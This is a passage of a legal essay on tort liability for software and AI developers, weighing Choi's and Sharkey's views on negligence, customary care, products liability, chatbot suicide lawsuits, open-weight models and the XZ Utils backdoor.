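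EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Testing could never establish this, since the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. But the proofs do not cover every way of using the libraries. They also do not show that the libraries give correct answers, so a pump program that delivered ten times the prescribed dose without crashing could have the same guarantee.

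The premise that testing cannot remove every error still holds, since Claude found bugs in these heavily tested libraries that had gone undetected for years. The premise that complex code always contains errors now needs a qualification, because developers can prove that some programs are free of certain kinds of error. The pump's manufacturer could seek a proof that the software never commands a flow above the limit the nurse entered. Such a proof would rule out the tenfold overdose unless the hardware failed or the nurse entered the wrong limit.

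This weakens the case for deferring to developers about errors that proofs can exclude. Choi says courts stop treating an occupation as a profession when his three conditions fade, as they have with some architects and engineers. Hoenig says courts should judge a car by the technology practicably available when it was built. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer of a pump sold in 2020 did not need proofs that were then impractical. If it sold a similar pump in 2028, a jury applying reasonable care could ask why the manufacturer had not obtained them. Under customary care, the manufacturer could answer that its competitors had not obtained them either.

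## Why Choi rejects the same protections for AI

Choi is much less willing to let courts defer to the customs of AI developers than to those of ordinary programmers, and he would not exempt people who give their models away.

### Fault as the starting point

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi argues that most proposals for making AI safe focus on the system and overlook the people who design, test and maintain it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, ties some obligations to the amount of computing power used to train a model. Other proposals compare AI systems to children or wild animals. Choi thinks this focus lets engineers "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others". He wants courts to begin with fault and ask whether the developers were careful enough.

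The usual standard would be reasonable care, which makes no allowance for amateurs. An unpaid hobbyist would have to know the common techniques that a prudent modeler knows, though not the latest research. Courts could still distinguish between jobs, and might expect the equivalent of a doctorate from someone who designs a model but not from someone who cleans its training data.

Choi also considers two heavier duties. A fiduciary duty would require developers to put users' interests ahead of their own, and a duty of "utmost care" would hold them to the same standard as innkeepers and railways. He doubts either would help, because he cannot tell what an engineer would have to do differently under either one.

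### Defences an AI company might raise

The diabetic with the insulin calculator might instead ask a chatbot, which recommends 40 units when the correct dose is 4. The chatbot's developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this answer. Choi replies that the exact manner of an injury does not matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. A developer whose chatbot answers medical questions can foresee that some answers will be dangerously wrong.

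The company might also argue that the model was an intervening actor, whose independent decision broke the causal chain between the developers and the injury. Choi finds this much less persuasive. If the model is that unpredictable, the developers are probably responsible for releasing it without proper controls.

Misuse is a better defence, particularly when a user deliberately tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. But courts have sometimes treated even criminal attacks as foreseeable. In 2003, a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks sue airlines for careless passenger screening. Choi concedes in *AI Malpractice* that victims will often struggle to prove that developers could have foreseen and fixed a particular weakness before someone exploited it.

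Choi thinks the original developer has a stronger argument when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. If a start-up retrained the chatbot on its own medical data and the retraining caused the error, the diabetic might have a claim only against the start-up.

Section 230 is a doubtful defence for chatbots because it covers content that other people provide, and the chatbot itself generated the advice to take 40 units. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had only reproduced a web page.

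Even if all these defences fail, a plaintiff who cannot see how the company trained or tested the model may find it very hard to prove carelessness.

### Products liability as an alternative

Products liability might spare the diabetic some of this difficulty by focusing on the chatbot's design. Choi accepts that the fiction of treating a product as defective independently of its makers may be useful when the product is finished when it is sold. He fears that with AI, this fiction encourages companies to release models, let users adapt them, and then disclaim responsibility for the results. He also questions whether a chatbot is a product when teams of people continually manage and change it.

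Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to examine the product because developers' practices are often opaque. She compares AI to prescription drugs. Clinical trials miss some dangers that appear only when a larger and more varied population takes a drug, and the federal regulator cannot closely monitor all 11,000 drugs on the market. Lawsuits reveal hidden risks and give manufacturers a reason to keep testing. Sharkey would eventually combine such suits with government review before release, but she thinks products liability can serve in the meantime.

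Sharkey would classify AI as a product because it can cause grave harm on a massive scale. That is a good reason for some kind of liability, but it does not explain why negligence would be inadequate.

She has a better answer to the objection that AI keeps changing, because manufacturers can already have a duty to warn about dangers they discover after a sale. She also relies on Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, the developer of an image generator might have to act on learning that users were retraining it to produce sexual images of children. But the Court confined its rule to maritime law and to equipment that required the dangerous part, whereas an image generator works without such retraining.

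Choi and Sharkey disagree less than it first appears, since Sharkey acknowledges that most courts now judge designs by weighing their risks against their benefits. Under either approach, a court would ask whether the company should have built a safer chatbot. Choi would put more weight on what the developers knew and did, and Sharkey on what the chatbot does.

The best-known chatbot case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, did not require a choice between negligence and products liability. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the company's app, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims under both theories. The judge treated the app as a product for complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined,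 at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the company had been careless. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, relied on both theories when they sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a qualified defence of negligence. According to the abstract in The ALI Adviser, only negligence is broad enough to cover all the important ways a powerful model might cause harm. A company might use a dangerous model internally without selling it, fail to stop thieves from copying it, or supply a sound model to a customer it should not have trusted. A product defect claim fits none of these cases well. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence takes better account of benefits that go to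 the public instead of the developer.

Ramakrishnan would nevertheless extend the duty of care in negligence to some economic and emotional injuries, where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from products liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the failure itself, as when a new car's brakes suddenly stop working. A similar rule in negligence could help the diabetic, who cannot reconstruct the chatbot's training. But the more readily juries infer carelessness from a bad answer, the less they need to examine the developers' conduct, and the closer the law comes to strict liability.

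### Whether to defer to AI developers

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi examines whether AI developers meet his three conditions for customary care, which concern uncertain knowledge, unavoidable harm and society's need for the service.

Choi finds less room for judgment in AI than in ordinary software. Programmers write each instruction themselves, whereas AI developers choose a network structure, training data and various settings, and an algorithm then produces the model. AI developers mostly reuse choices that have worked before, but they still depend on trial and error because they have no theory for predicting which settings will work best.

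He also considers AI easier to test. Developers commonly hold back between a fifth and a half of their data from training and check how well the model handles it. Choi argues that because a neural network represents a smooth mathematical function, its results on a sample help predict its results in other cases, whereas ordinary code can fail at any point.

This contrast fits a program that sorts photographs better than a chatbot. Choi acknowledges that models often perform worse in use than in tests, that malicious inputs can make them behave strangely, and that newly generated text is hard to score. A developer deciding how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager has no set of correct answers to test it against.

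The condition about harm is easier to satisfy. Models only approximate the world, so even competent developers will produce some models that make serious mistakes. Accurate models can also cause harm, for example when a hiring system reproduces an employer's past discrimination. Choi concludes that the first two conditions favor customary care, though less clearly than they do for software.

Choi thought in 2024 that AI did not yet meet the third condition. Most AI services only improved existing ones, and several cities had banned facial recognition. Leading figures in the field were warning that AI might threaten human existence, which gave courts little reason to trust the field's customs. Choi therefore compared AI to early aviation, for which lawmakers had imposed strict liability, and preferred the same rule for AI for the time being.

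This is hard to reconcile with his statement later that year that "fault should be the default". In the later essay, he still considered strict liability the right policy for people who think AI is not ready for public release. But he objected that it works well only if developers know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost, and that otherwise it penalises them without producing useful information.

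Under both positions, the makers of AI would not be exempt, but what a victim must prove differs. Under strict liability, the chatbot company would pay for the diabetic's injury without anyone asking how its engineers had worked. Choi criticises other approaches for avoiding that question, so the later position fits better with the rest of his work.

The argument for temporary strict liability has also weakened since 2024. Choi said that courts should reconsider the standard once AI became an ordinary part of everyday life, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week. But mass use does not make a service essential. If every companion chatbot disappeared, some users would be distressed, but few would suffer as people do when their town loses its doctors. Losing an AI system could cause serious harm at a hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around it. The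 right standard therefore depends on the service, and for most chatbots ordinary reasonable care seems more appropriate than deference.

Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell, agrees that strict liability is preferable in the near term but calls Choi's analysis of the third condition "slightly perfunctory". She says that words like "substantial", "serious" and "essential" are vague. Juries often apply vague words to particular facts, but judges choose the standard of care, and their choice can become a precedent that is hard to change. She also asks why courts must choose one standard for all AI work, given that a pharmacist who accidentally fills a prescription with the wrong drug may be held to ordinary reasonable care.

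Choi uses OpenAI to show how much depends on the choice between reasonable care and customary care. In March 2023, the company described the harms it had identified in its technology and its attempts to reduce them. A jury applying reasonable care could decide that those attempts were inadequate. Under customary care, OpenAI could answer that it had done more than most of its competitors.

### Code and models released for free

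The supposed exemption for free releases is modeled on charitable immunity. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi recounts that this immunity began in Massachusetts in 1876 and spread to about forty states, most of which abandoned it from the 1940s onwards. Judges saw no good reason to excuse a charity for carelessness that would make a kind individual liable, and by then charities could buy insurance cheaply.

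Legislators then worried that businesses would stop donating food. California passed a law to protect donors in 1977, and within about ten years every state had one, but none gave complete immunity. A 1996 federal law protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, except for intentional misconduct or gross negligence (especially serious carelessness).

Blood donations led to a similar compromise. Nearly every state rules out strict liability for infected blood, because patients need transfusions and no test could detect every infection. Victims can still sue for negligence. Courts have mostly judged blood banks by professional custom, but some switched to the ordinary standard of reasonable care, probably because of evidence that the industry had ignored available safeguards.

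These examples show that the law can encourage generosity without granting immunity, but they are weaker evidence of how volunteers would respond to liability. Choi cites a 2006 article that found no documented lawsuit against any food donor, and the defendants in blood cases are usually blood banks or hospitals rather than donors. The comparison is therefore a better argument for imposing duties on platforms that distribute code than on individual programmers.

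Choi proposes duties of care for both the people who donate code and the sites that host it. He would judge donors by professional custom or make them liable only for gross negligence, and he leans towards custom because programmers have no agreed safety rules. Many volunteers could not afford to pay damages, but he hopes the risk of liability would discourage careless amateurs. Sites such as GitHub, which he calls "code banks", might have to verify contributors' identities, scan for known vulnerabilities and require more than one maintainer for critical projects.

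The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in almost every Linux system, is a useful test of these duties. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. A contributor with an invented identity spent more than a year earning his trust, gained the power to change the code in 2023 and added a hidden backdoor in 2024. Another programmer noticed the backdoor before it spread widely. Collin would probably not be liable for gross negligence, because he was the target of a patient deception. An identity check might have exposed the attacker, although a government hacking team could have supplied false documents. Requiring a second maintainer might not have helped, because the attacker had offered to be one.

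Choi's exemption for academic publication would be easier to apply if researchers posted code on a platform reserved for research, where nobody would mistake it for a finished component. Code that later became widely used could lose the exemption.

Choi says that the same principles extend to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Choi adds in the abstract of *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that critics have wasted effort disputing whether particular models deserve the label "open source", since liability should not depend on openness. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also reject a simple division between open and closed AI. If openness is a matter of degree, a court would have trouble deciding which models qualified for an exemption.

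A company can quickly correct a chatbot it hosts, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Open-weight developers must therefore take most of their care before release, for example by testing how easily users can remove the safeguards. They can also invoke the retraining defence, which Choi considers relatively strong. They could thus defeat many claims even without a special exemption, unless courts decide that the harmful retraining was foreseeable.

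AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that proposed restrictions would deter developers from releasing the most capable open models. It objects to federal licensing proposals and to state bills that would make developers liable for other people's misuse or modifications. Negligence liability would burden developers less than licensing or automatic liability for misuse, but a cautious company might still withhold a model whose later uses it could not control.

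Choi takes seriously a similar worry about ordinary code, that fear of liability could lead maintainers to withdraw from important open-source projects. He cites a study estimating that users derive $8.8 trillion in value from widely used open-source software. He replies that the main shortage is of skilled maintenance, not free code, and cites a report that found only 11 per cent of open-source projects were actively maintained. Losing some careless contributions might therefore do little harm, but Choi has no direct evidence that liability would drive away careless contributors and keep skilled ones.

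The free-speech objection is that publishing source code is expression. American courts have accepted this, but usually give code only limited protection because it also does things when a computer runs it. Choi concludes that free speech will rarely defeat a negligence claim over code that injures someone. Model weights seem even less like speech, since people run them and almost nobody reads them.

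Identity checks are more vulnerable to this objection. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state. Choi answers that "code is not cash" and that preventing attacks on software is a stronger reason for collecting names than California's general concern about fraud. He accepts that registration would deter some contributors, especially those who value anonymity.
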